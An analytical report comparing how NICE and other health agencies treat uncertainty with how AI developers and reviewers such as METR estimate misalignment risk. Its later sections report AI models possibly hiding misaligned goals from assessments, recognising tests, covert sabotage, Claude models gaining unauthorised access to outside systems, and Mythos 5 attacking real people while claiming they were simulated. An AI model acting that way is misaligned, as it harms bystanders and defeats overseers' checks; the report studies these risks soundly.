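Analysts adopted sampling quickly but often did not justify their inputs. Of the 15 reports that Andronis and colleagues examined, 13 included a probabilistic analysis, and 12 of those showed an acceptability curve. Only one report clearly explained its choice of distributions, only one considered correlations between inputs, and two estimated the value of further information. Where reports gave the number of runs, it was usually between 1,000 and 10,000.

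NICE's guidance on the same 15 topics gives some idea of how its committees used the results. In 12 cases the committee discussed doubts about particular inputs, very often the effectiveness data. In nine, sensitivity analysis helped identify groups of patients for whom the treatment was better or worse value. The guidance rarely included ranges of ICERs, and those it did include seem to have come from deterministic analyses. Andronis and colleagues suggest that committee members may have understood the probabilistic results poorly, or may have found the deterministic ones more useful.

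In interviews from 2003 and 2004, before the requirement took effect, committee members strongly supported probabilistic analysis because it indicated the uncertainty around the ICER, but they worried that analysts could understate that uncertainty by sampling only some of the inputs. Some thought that greater uncertainty should make a refusal more likely.

Adalsteinsson and Toumi (2013), in *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis*, compared NICE's decisions with the probability that each treatment was cost-effective. They found 31 assessments on NICE's website that reported this probability. About two-thirds of the assessments in their search did not report it, years after probabilistic sensitivity analysis became compulsory.

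| Probability of being cost-effective | Assessments | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 10 | 2 |
| 40% or more | 21 | 17 |

For assessments that gave probabilities at several prices per QALY, the table uses the probability at the lowest price, as Adalsteinsson and Toumi did in their ranking. They concluded that NICE seemed to want at least a 40% probability that a treatment was cost-effective, and that the ICER was not a robust driver of decisions. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because they did not test the ICER separately and acknowledged that a treatment with a low ICER will usually have a high probability of being cost-effective. The assessments also used different prices per QALY, from £15,000 to £70,000. Adalsteinsson worked for the drug company Novo Nordisk, and Toumi had been a consultant to several drug companies.

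A 40% cut-off would not necessarily mean that NICE accepted drugs that were poor value on average. At £35,000, the drug in the worked example has a 40% probability of being cost-effective but a positive mean net benefit. The four refusals above 40% are more informative. In those cases the committees doubted the economic evidence, the model or the calculation of the ICER. One of the refused drugs, dasatinib for leukaemia, had an 81% probability of being cost-effective, but that probability depended on a model whose result the committee did not trust.

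Sampling also does not remove bias, because a distribution centred on an overly favourable value gives an uncertain result that is still too favourable. Companies have tended to assume lower benefits for the existing treatment, and lower costs for their own treatment, than independent assessors did for the same appraisal.

### When the model was too slow to sample

A recent appraisal of kidney cancer treatments tested the exception for slow models. The external assessment group, a team at the University of Exeter, built a model that followed patients through successive treatments. *Probabilistic analysis*, part of the documentation for the model's code, explains that a full probabilistic run for one group of patients would have taken about 37.5 hours on eight processor cores. The team had many scenarios to run, and 50 of them would have taken about 11 weeks at that speed.

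The team therefore used a deterministic base case. It argued that representing the whole course of treatment, including how earlier treatments affect later ones, was worth more than measuring parameter uncertainty with a simpler model. It did a probabilistic analysis only for its own base case, not for the scenarios.

The team simplified the model to make even that feasible. The full version tracked how long each patient had been at each stage of treatment, which took most of the computing time. For the probabilistic run, the team assumed that a patient's chance of leaving a later stage did not depend on the time already spent there, so that time no longer had to be tracked. This was reasonable because none of the later treatments had stopping rules or complicated costs that depended on time. The team ran the simplified version on the university's high-performance computers.

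The team kept some inputs fixed, including the coefficients of a published formula it used to adjust quality-of-life scores for age and sex. It did not vary these coefficients because the source did not report how their errors were correlated, and varying each one separately could have given misleading results.

The justification was fairly strong because the team explained what it had given up and still provided a partial check. However, the probabilistic mean came from a slightly different model, so any difference from the base case could be due to the simplification. Running the simplified model once at the base values would show how much of the difference came from the simplification.

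Under NICE's manual, preferring a particular model or software does not excuse an inadequate account of uncertainty. A developer with a slow simulation would have to show, as the Exeter team tried to, that the simulation's extra detail matters more to the decision than the missing uncertainty analysis.

### How committees act on uncertainty

NICE has no fixed limit on the ICER. Below £25,000 per QALY, a committee will usually recommend the treatment on the basis of the estimate, although it can refuse if it doubts the inputs or considers the ICER too uncertain. Above £25,000, it also considers how certain the ICER is, what benefits the model has missed and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the higher the ICER, the stronger the case has to be. Doubt therefore in effect lowers the ICER that a committee will accept, and its decision on a treatment with an ICER of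 £32,000 may depend on how good the evidence is.

Committees also want more certainty when a treatment would have a large effect on NHS resources. They can accept more uncertainty for rare diseases, treatments mainly for children, and innovative and complex technologies, because good evidence is harder to collect. But NICE tells them to be cautious if the company has not produced the best evidence that could reasonably be expected, for example if it ran a small trial when it could easily have run a larger one.

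A company can also cut its price. In the worked example, a discount of £3,000 per patient lowers the ICER to £24,000. At a threshold of £35,000 per QALY, the probability that the drug is cost-effective rises from 40% to 60%, and the expected value of perfect information falls from £2,700 to £1,300. The evidence about the drug is unchanged, but a wrong decision would now cost the NHS less. A committee can sometimes also limit its recommendation to patients for whom the evidence is stronger.

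If more data could settle the matter, the committee can recommend a medicine with managed access, meaning that the NHS pays for it for a limited time while the company or others collect evidence. The medicine must meet these conditions:

- it has a plausible chance of being cost-effective at the current price
- trials or records of NHS patients are expected to provide evidence that could support a recommendation
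- it is feasible to collect that evidence within a reasonable time, at most five years, without undue burden

The money comes from dedicated funds, and the committee bases its decision on a temporary price that compensates for some of the uncertainty. A group checks progress, with members from NICE, the NHS, the company and the organisations that hold the data. Longer agreements may have a review halfway through, after which NICE can change the data collection or, in exceptional cases, withdraw the recommendation. NICE can also withdraw it if the company fails to meet its commitments or to make a complete submission at the end.

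The committee cannot recommend managed access a second time. It has to decide whether to recommend the medicine for routine use, and if it refuses, new patients can no longer receive it. This deadline gives the company a strong reason to produce the promised data. Managed access is only for uncertainty that evidence can resolve, which is one reason the overall assessment has to identify the uncertainties that are likely to remain. A company can also include a timeline showing when each study's results are due and which uncertainties they should reduce.

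When the evidence is weaker still, a committee can recommend a treatment only for use in research, which does not oblige the NHS to fund it. If further evidence is unlikely to help, the committee does not recommend the treatment.

### Whether forecasts matched later data

The usual way to check uncertainty estimates is to count how often the true value falls inside the stated interval. Sculpher and colleagues wrote in 2004 that NICE was issuing guidance on about 20 technologies a year. If 20 independent 95% intervals were accurate, the chance of four or more true values falling outside them would be less than 2%. Following up one year's appraisals could therefore expose serious overconfidence.

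NICE has not kept such a record. According to Latimer and Adler, it typically reviews an appraisal after three years, but the review is seldom thorough unless the drug is in the Cancer Drugs Fund. Those drugs are an unrepresentative sample, because committees placed them in the fund when the evidence was especially uncertain.

In the nivolumab appraisal, later data did test a forecast. When follow-up in the original trial ended, 36% of the patients on nivolumab were still alive, compared with 18% of those on docetaxel, according to Kearns and colleagues. The average benefit depended heavily on how long those survivors would live. The new data showed that the conservative exponential curve had underestimated the time before the disease got worse, but did not settle the dispute over overall survival.

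In other appraisals, the choice between credible models can matter more than the sampling error within any one of them. For pembrolizumab in oesophageal cancer, the committee found four approaches credible, and their estimates of the gain ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 QALYs. A 95% interval calculated with only one of them would leave out that disagreement, so there would be little reason to expect it to contain the true value 95% of the time.

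Analysts can test a forecasting method without waiting years for new data. Bakker, Thielen and colleagues (2023), in *Extrapolating empirical long-term survival data*, used long-term survival data on patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, from a randomised trial and a patient registry. They cut the data off early, fitted curves to what remained and compared the forecasts with the longer follow-up. An analyst could use the same design to count how often the forecasts' stated intervals contain the observed result. The test is less informative about a new type of drug, because survival on it may follow a pattern absent from the old data.

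### Agencies with different requirements

Companies applying to South Korea's health insurance system used probabilistic analysis much less often. *How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis?* examined 50 submissions from 2014 to 2018 and found that 49 included a one-way analysis, but only 18 included a probabilistic one and only two varied two inputs together. Reviewers therefore usually saw which inputs mattered on their own but not how likely the treatment was to be cost-effective.

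In Germany, by contrast, a new drug's manufacturer normally has to show an added benefit over existing treatment but does not have to model cost per QALY. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care assesses the evidence and grades its certainty as proof, an indication or a hint of added benefit. A joint committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers makes the formal decision, which informs price negotiations.

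The German grades depend mainly on the number, quality and consistency of the studies. Grading this way avoids long forecasts and the arbitrary distributions that critics of NICE's requirement complained about. But a grade does not give the probability that a price is too high or how much it would be worth to find out, so the negotiators must judge how much a grade of "hint" should lower the price.

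## How AI developers report the uncertainty in their risk estimates

AI developers mostly describe risk in words, much as German assessors grade evidence as proof, an indication or a hint. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes long risk reports that end in ratings such as "low". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind mainly compare their models' capabilities with thresholds. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that most published attempts to estimate AI risk measured only capabilities and did not estimate the likelihood or severity of harm.

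### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It has since published a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an update on the model Mythos Preview, and two general risk reports. The table shows how Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models changed.

| Report | Overall rating |
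|---|---|
| Pilot, summer 2025 (Claude Opus 4 and 4.1) | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Low |

The ratings show that the risk rose but not by how much. A change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. In the running example, the developer might call R "very low" whether it used the best guess of 2.3×10⁻⁴ or the mean of about 10⁻³, although only the first is clearly below the acceptance line.

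Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. It lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic divides unintentional misalignment into three kinds, breaks the risk from each into factors, and rates the factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
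|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Included in expected harm | Low | Likely |

This is close to the structure of the running example, but the probabilities are given in words, which readers cannot multiply. EFSA, the EU's adviser on food risks, avoids the problem by giving each term a range, and on its scale "very unlikely" means 5–10%. If that range applied to the second row, and "somewhat likely" meant a 60% chance that safeguards would work, there would be a 2–4% chance that a model had this kind of misalignment and that safeguards would fail to stop it from causing a catastrophe if it tried. Few people would call that low unless such a model was also unlikely to try. The 60% is invented, and Anthropic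 may not use "very unlikely" as EFSA does, but the calculation shows how much the risk estimate depends on what the words mean.

Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" in that row with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It judges that each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can reasonably be combined into a strong one if they are independent, but much of this evidence relies on the report's first claim, that the models probably cannot misbehave without the company noticing.

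An assumption shared by several lines of evidence can greatly affect a risk estimate. Suppose a model has a 10% prior chance of being misaligned, and four lines of evidence would each look reassuring for all aligned models and a quarter of misaligned ones. If the four are independent, a misaligned model passes all of them with probability 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, and the chance of misalignment after it passes falls to 0.04%. If there is also a 5% chance that a misaligned model could hide well enough to fool all four, and they are otherwise independent, the chance of misalignment after the same evidence is 0.6%, about 14 times higher.

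Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. The chapter's list of limitations includes the possibilities that models are better at covert action or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale, and that some forms of misalignment are harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A nuclear licensee would have to show how the result changes under each credible alternative. Anthropic's chapter has no section devoted to that kind of sensitivity analysis. It does include Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly independent, since Claude's own alignment is in question.

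Ratings can also change because a safeguard was weaker than the developer thought. According to a commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons worsened after the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. A range on the original estimate would have covered this only if someone had listed "the classifier is not fully working" as an uncertainty.

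### Capability thresholds and safety cases

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

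The thresholds determine when OpenAI needs safeguards, but "sufficiently minimized" sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain afterwards. Without one, a reviewer cannot calculate a switching value or say how far a model is from unacceptable risk. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

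In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

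OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, is organised around safeguards at each stage of a model's life: containment during research, testing and monitoring when staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. The NRC also demands "several layers of protection", but it wants an estimate of the remaining risk as well.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise relies on capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Touzet and colleagues object to treating capability results as risk estimates, because a capability is only a source of risk. The harm also depends on who uses the model, what they aim at and each step between the capability and the damage. In the running example, a capability test would help estimate h but would provide no information about p.

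### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, is the closest published equivalent to an NRC or NICE critique. METR rated whether the evidence for each main claim was clear and the reasoning sound, and said whether it agreed with the claim. It called an issue "significant" if it added meaningful uncertainty to a claim without changing the report's main conclusion. The table shows METR's verdicts on the four general claims.

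| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring | Significant issues | Agree |

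The third claim is about the miss rate, m, which provided all the apparent safety margin in the running example. METR doubted this claim partly because testers had found some less serious misbehaviour that the alignment assessment missed, so it might have missed more. METR also thought the model could probably recognise some of the artificial scenarios.

METR also objected that Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees to show that the model's autonomous abilities were limited. METR wanted Anthropic to make more falsifiable predictions, for example about which long tasks the model could complete.

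METR also complained that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how often a model would have to misbehave, or in what way, before the company would conclude that the model had dangerous goals. In other words, Anthropic had not given a switching value. METR classed this complaint as minor, but it may deserve more weight, because a developer that doesn't say in advance what result would change its mind can explain away almost anything an audit finds.

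The review uncovered errors. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some answers led METR to drop or downgrade its objections, while others raised new doubts. Anthropic disclosed that a scan of its training environments for bad incentives had failed on 4% of them, although a basic human check found nothing more worrying in that 4%. It also said one test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in other experiments.

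METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks help rule out gross errors, but they are weak evidence about a rare event. In the running example, a model exactly on the acceptance line would have a 99.9% chance of causing no serious harm during its entire period of use.

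Anthropic also included a chapter on automated research in its February *Risk Report* (2026), arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. The main problem was another staff survey, which had too few respondents, coarse answer options and questions whose framing could affect the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

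The NRC's reviewers criticised the Reactor Safety Study for similar problems, though they praised its method. Even when a conclusion is correct, the argument for it provides little assurance if it would have looked the same had the conclusion been false.

### An estimate close to the line

For one risk, Anthropic has set a numerical threshold, which is reached when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI assistance. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

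Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

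In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic intended as an early warning.

METR then made its own estimate and explained its uncertainty in a way the August report had not. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare how quickly Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with how quickly they had improved before.

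| METR's estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Best estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across different ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | Around 1.3 or 3 |

The confidence interval covers only statistical error. The choice of method matters at least as much, particularly at the low end, where it lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 1.1. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

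The best estimate of 1.9 is just below two, but the confidence interval extends to 2.8, so the data cannot establish whether the true figure is above or below two. Anyone relying on a claim that it is below two should know this. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If only that part counted towards the threshold, the best estimate would be about 1.7. A developer therefore has to define exactly what its threshold measures before it can say whether it has been crossed.

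### Access and redaction

Anthropic's policy for the pilot was to redact text that would increase the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. It showed the full text to METR and to an internal team that tests its safety arguments, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

The redaction process worked fairly well for the Opus 4.6 report. METR checked five redactions, four of them made to protect intellectual property, and found that publishing the text would have done Anthropic some harm and added little to public understanding of the risk. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

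For the November assessment, by contrast, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

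METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a useful minimum because readers can see where the gaps are. But the table cannot replace the evidence, much of which, as METR pointed out, had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation and cannot rerun the analysis with different assumptions.

Access also varies between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. After receiving Anthropic's comments, METR made only minor changes and left its conclusions unchanged. An NRC licensee cannot veto the NRC's evaluation, but when a company can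 veto reviews, readers cannot be sure that the published ones are representative.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign the Code agree to model these risks and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can express these estimates as a probability distribution, but a qualitative score such as "low" can be enough.

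The Code is stricter about how signatories use the estimate than about the estimate itself. Signatories must leave a safety margin that allows for limitations and uncertainties in the risk assessment and the safeguards. They must also justify their conclusion that the risk is acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions resemble a switching value expressed in words. In the running example, a developer could meet this requirement by stating that its case would fail if p were above 0.35 or h above 0.044.

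California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models. The law does not require a probability, a range or a sensitivity analysis. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

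OpenAI has written a single governance framework to meet both sets of rules. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might circumvent oversight. A developer could satisfy either law without telling readers how likely its risk estimate is to be wrong.

### Putting a number on confidence in a safety case

A safety case usually ends in a claim such as "deploying this model does not pose an unacceptable risk", and reviewers need to know how confident they should be in it. In 2025 Steve Barrett and colleagues tried to work this out for a case whose main claim was that a model lacked the capability to give meaningful help to cyberattackers. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from established safety engineering that breaks the main claim into smaller ones and looks for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false.

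They found numerical confidence hard to establish, partly because doubts accumulate. Suppose the top claim holds only if ten smaller claims are all true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the assessor does not know how the doubts are related, the probability could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Evidence for the ten claims often comes from the same tests and the same team, so the assessor can rarely defend a precise figure within that range.

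Barrett and colleagues also tried to make judgements about the smallest claims easier to reproduce by replacing the experts in the Delphi method with language models. In this method, participants give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Anyone can repeat the exercise with the models and read the reasoning, but the judgements may still be inaccurate. Copies of one model may share errors even more than the ice-sheet experts did, and it is awkward to rely on a model's opinion about the safety of similar models.

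Trying to produce numbers was still useful because it exposed weak points in the argument and showed which defeaters to investigate first. The NRC likewise kept using PRA for comparisons after it stopped trusting the Reactor Safety Study's overall risk estimate.

### Building a risk model for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from scenarios, as nuclear probabilistic risk assessment does. A power plant has valves and pumps with known failure rates, but analysts cannot yet divide a neural network into comparable parts. An AI system may also fail in new ways that nobody has included in the risk model.

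The method begins with the AI system's features, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can use. Assessors look for hazards connected with each feature and trace how those hazards could lead to harm in society. Guided by reference examples, they estimate the likelihood and severity of each pathway and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

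The estimates are in broad bands, typically one order of magnitude wide. Wisakanto and colleagues compare these to probability bounds and consider them more defensible than exact probabilities when there is little history to draw on. But multiplying the bands produces a wider one. In the running example, suppose p lies between 0.03 and 0.3, m between 0.06 and 0.6, and h between 0.003 and 0.03, with f at its base value. R could then be anywhere from 5.8×10⁻⁶ to 6.4×10⁻³, a range that spans a factor of about 1,100 and includes the acceptance line.

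Touzet and colleagues want analysts to combine scenarios with numbers and to model how the steps depend on each other, which they say published work on AI risk tends to overlook. They recommend structured expert judgement with calibration tests, sampling, and networks of conditional probabilities. They think a risk model should supply evidence to a safety case. A safety case is not meant to list every important scenario or estimate its likelihood, so it cannot replace the model.

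A comparison of nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations found that all five combined probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which apply no matter how unlikely an event is. It attributes part of the safety improvement in such industries to risk modelling, but better equipment, training and regulation arrived over the same decades, and a comparison of this kind cannot separate their effects from those of risk modelling.

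AI developers can currently do little deterministic safety analysis, because nobody can derive a large model's behaviour from its design. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. In the meantime, they suggest that regulators require developers to model the risks, that independent experts audit these risk models, and that regulators compare the results with limits policymakers have set in advance. Neither the EU Code nor California's law sets a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe, so a developer that estimated this probability today would have to decide for itself what level is acceptable.

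## Applying the precedents to residual misalignment risk

Regulators who agreed on every number in the running example could still disagree about whether to release the model. The table applies four acceptance rules to the result when h has the lognormal distribution used for sampling and the other inputs are held at their base values.

| Rule | Closest precedent | Figure to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
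| The mean of R must be below 10⁻³ | NRC, changes to a plant's licence | 6×10⁻⁴ | Passes |
| R must be below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence | NRC, accident simulations | 2.3×10⁻³ (95th percentile) | Fails |
| A committee weighs the chance that R is above 10⁻³ | NICE, error probability | 15% | No fixed limit |
| The highest possible R must be below 10⁻³ | Bounding analysis of minor hazards | 4×10⁻² | Fails by a factor of about 40 |

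A NICE committee would want to know how bad a wrong decision would be and what the model was worth to its users, neither of which is in the example. The upper bound comes from setting all four inputs to their worst values at once. Since the lower bound is 5×10⁻⁷, Ferson and Tucker would say that the bounds leave the question open, and under the last rule an open question leads to refusal.

Britain's nuclear regulator would probably give a fifth answer. If its basic safety level were 10⁻³, its objective would be 10⁻⁵, keeping the 100-fold gap in its own principles. The mean lies between the two, so the developer would have to adopt any further safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

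The evidence is identical in every row, so the outcome depends on the choice of rule. The first rule requires the mean of h to be below 0.044, and it is 0.026. Under the second, the 95th percentile of h would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.044. The last rule sets the other inputs to their worst values, so h could never exceed 0.0023, which is less than a quarter of the developer's best guess.

A developer that picked its rule after seeing these figures could get the answer it wanted. It should therefore state its rule before the audit and set a threshold to match, as NRC staff did. In the example, the 95th percentile is 3.8 times the mean, so switching from the mean to the 95th percentile without changing the threshold would make the test 3.8 times stricter.

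The pass under the first rule is also fragile, because it depends on treating p as known. When the developer samples all four inputs, the mean rises to about 1.0×10⁻³, which is the threshold.

### Estimating p and h without a failure record

Nuclear analysts can count past failures of valves and pumps. Nobody has a comparable record for p or h.

An AI developer can borrow data from older models and add layers of protection, as designers of new reactors do. The borrowed data would support much weaker conclusions, however, because a new reactor's pumps resemble old pumps and obey the same physics, while a neural network has no comparable parts.

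A record of AI model failures has begun to accumulate, but such a record is hard to use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

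Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of 1 in 47,000. Four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million, about 2,600 times lower. The first rate is more relevant to a model with internet access, since the model probably had no chance to break into anything in most of the 481 million transcripts. By comparison, different ways of counting reactor accidents changed the core damage rate by less than a factor of three. Neither AI rate gives h, but such incidents could help experts judge it.

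Developers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer that didn't count these cases as failures would set p too low.

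NICE accepts more uncertainty where good evidence is hard to collect, as with rare diseases and complex innovations. Critics worry that these exceptions could cover a large proportion of appraisals (*NICE's new methods*). Every new frontier AI model is innovative and complex, so if AI regulators copied the exception for complex innovations, it would apply to all of them.

Clarke, Ellis and Brownrigg (2021), in *The impact of rarity in NICE's health technology appraisals*, found that medicines for rare diseases spent an average of 370 days in NICE's process, compared with 277 for others. They also needed a second committee meeting more often and had worse outcomes. That study predates NICE's 2022 manual, but *Flexibility in assessment of rare disease technologies via NICE's single technology appraisal* also found that long appraisals often offset NICE's flexibility. An AI developer that asks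 for the same leniency should expect a longer review.

The reason for leniency is also weaker for AI. Refusing a drug for a rare disease can leave patients with no treatment, and those patients would bear much of the risk if the drug didn't work. A misaligned model, by contrast, could harm people who never used it.

### Experts who start far apart

The audit cannot settle a disagreement about p. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25.

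Suppose two reviewers of the running example disagreed as much about p. With h at its mean, the sceptic would calculate a risk of 6×10⁻⁶ and the other reviewer 1.7×10⁻³, which are on opposite sides of the line. A passed audit multiplies both reviewers' odds of misalignment by 0.21, so the ratio between their odds stays the same.

The NRC handled disagreement among experts in its severe-accident study by publishing each expert's distribution and reasoning beside the combined result, and a developer could do the same for p and h. But experiments could help settle the questions the nuclear experts were answering, such as how much hydrogen would form in a damaged reactor. Lohn reports that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments were useful. More test results may not resolve this disagreement, because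 the two groups differ on what counts as evidence.

A developer could also ask experts for R directly instead of for each input. Narrow questions about the inputs make it more likely that the experts picture the same scenario, and they show where the experts disagree. But the analyst chooses the formula, and experts who agree on every input may still reject the resulting R because the formula leaves out something they consider decisive. Asking both ways and comparing the results would reveal this.

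### Whether ignorance calls for bounds instead of probabilities

Lohn thinks that part of the disagreement comes from asking for a probability at all. If a die has three hidden faces and three visible ones, one with a star and two blank, someone who goes by the visible faces would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six faces is certain to have a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Two faces are certain to be blank and the other four could all have stars, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6.

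The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. Lohn argues that probability handles uncertainty about the roll of a die well, but not uncertainty about what is on its hidden faces. AI risk mostly involves the second kind of uncertainty, because there is no history of repeated catastrophes to learn from.

Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability of a catastrophe is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. The table shows how much ignorance this probability can leave out.

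| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |
| 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

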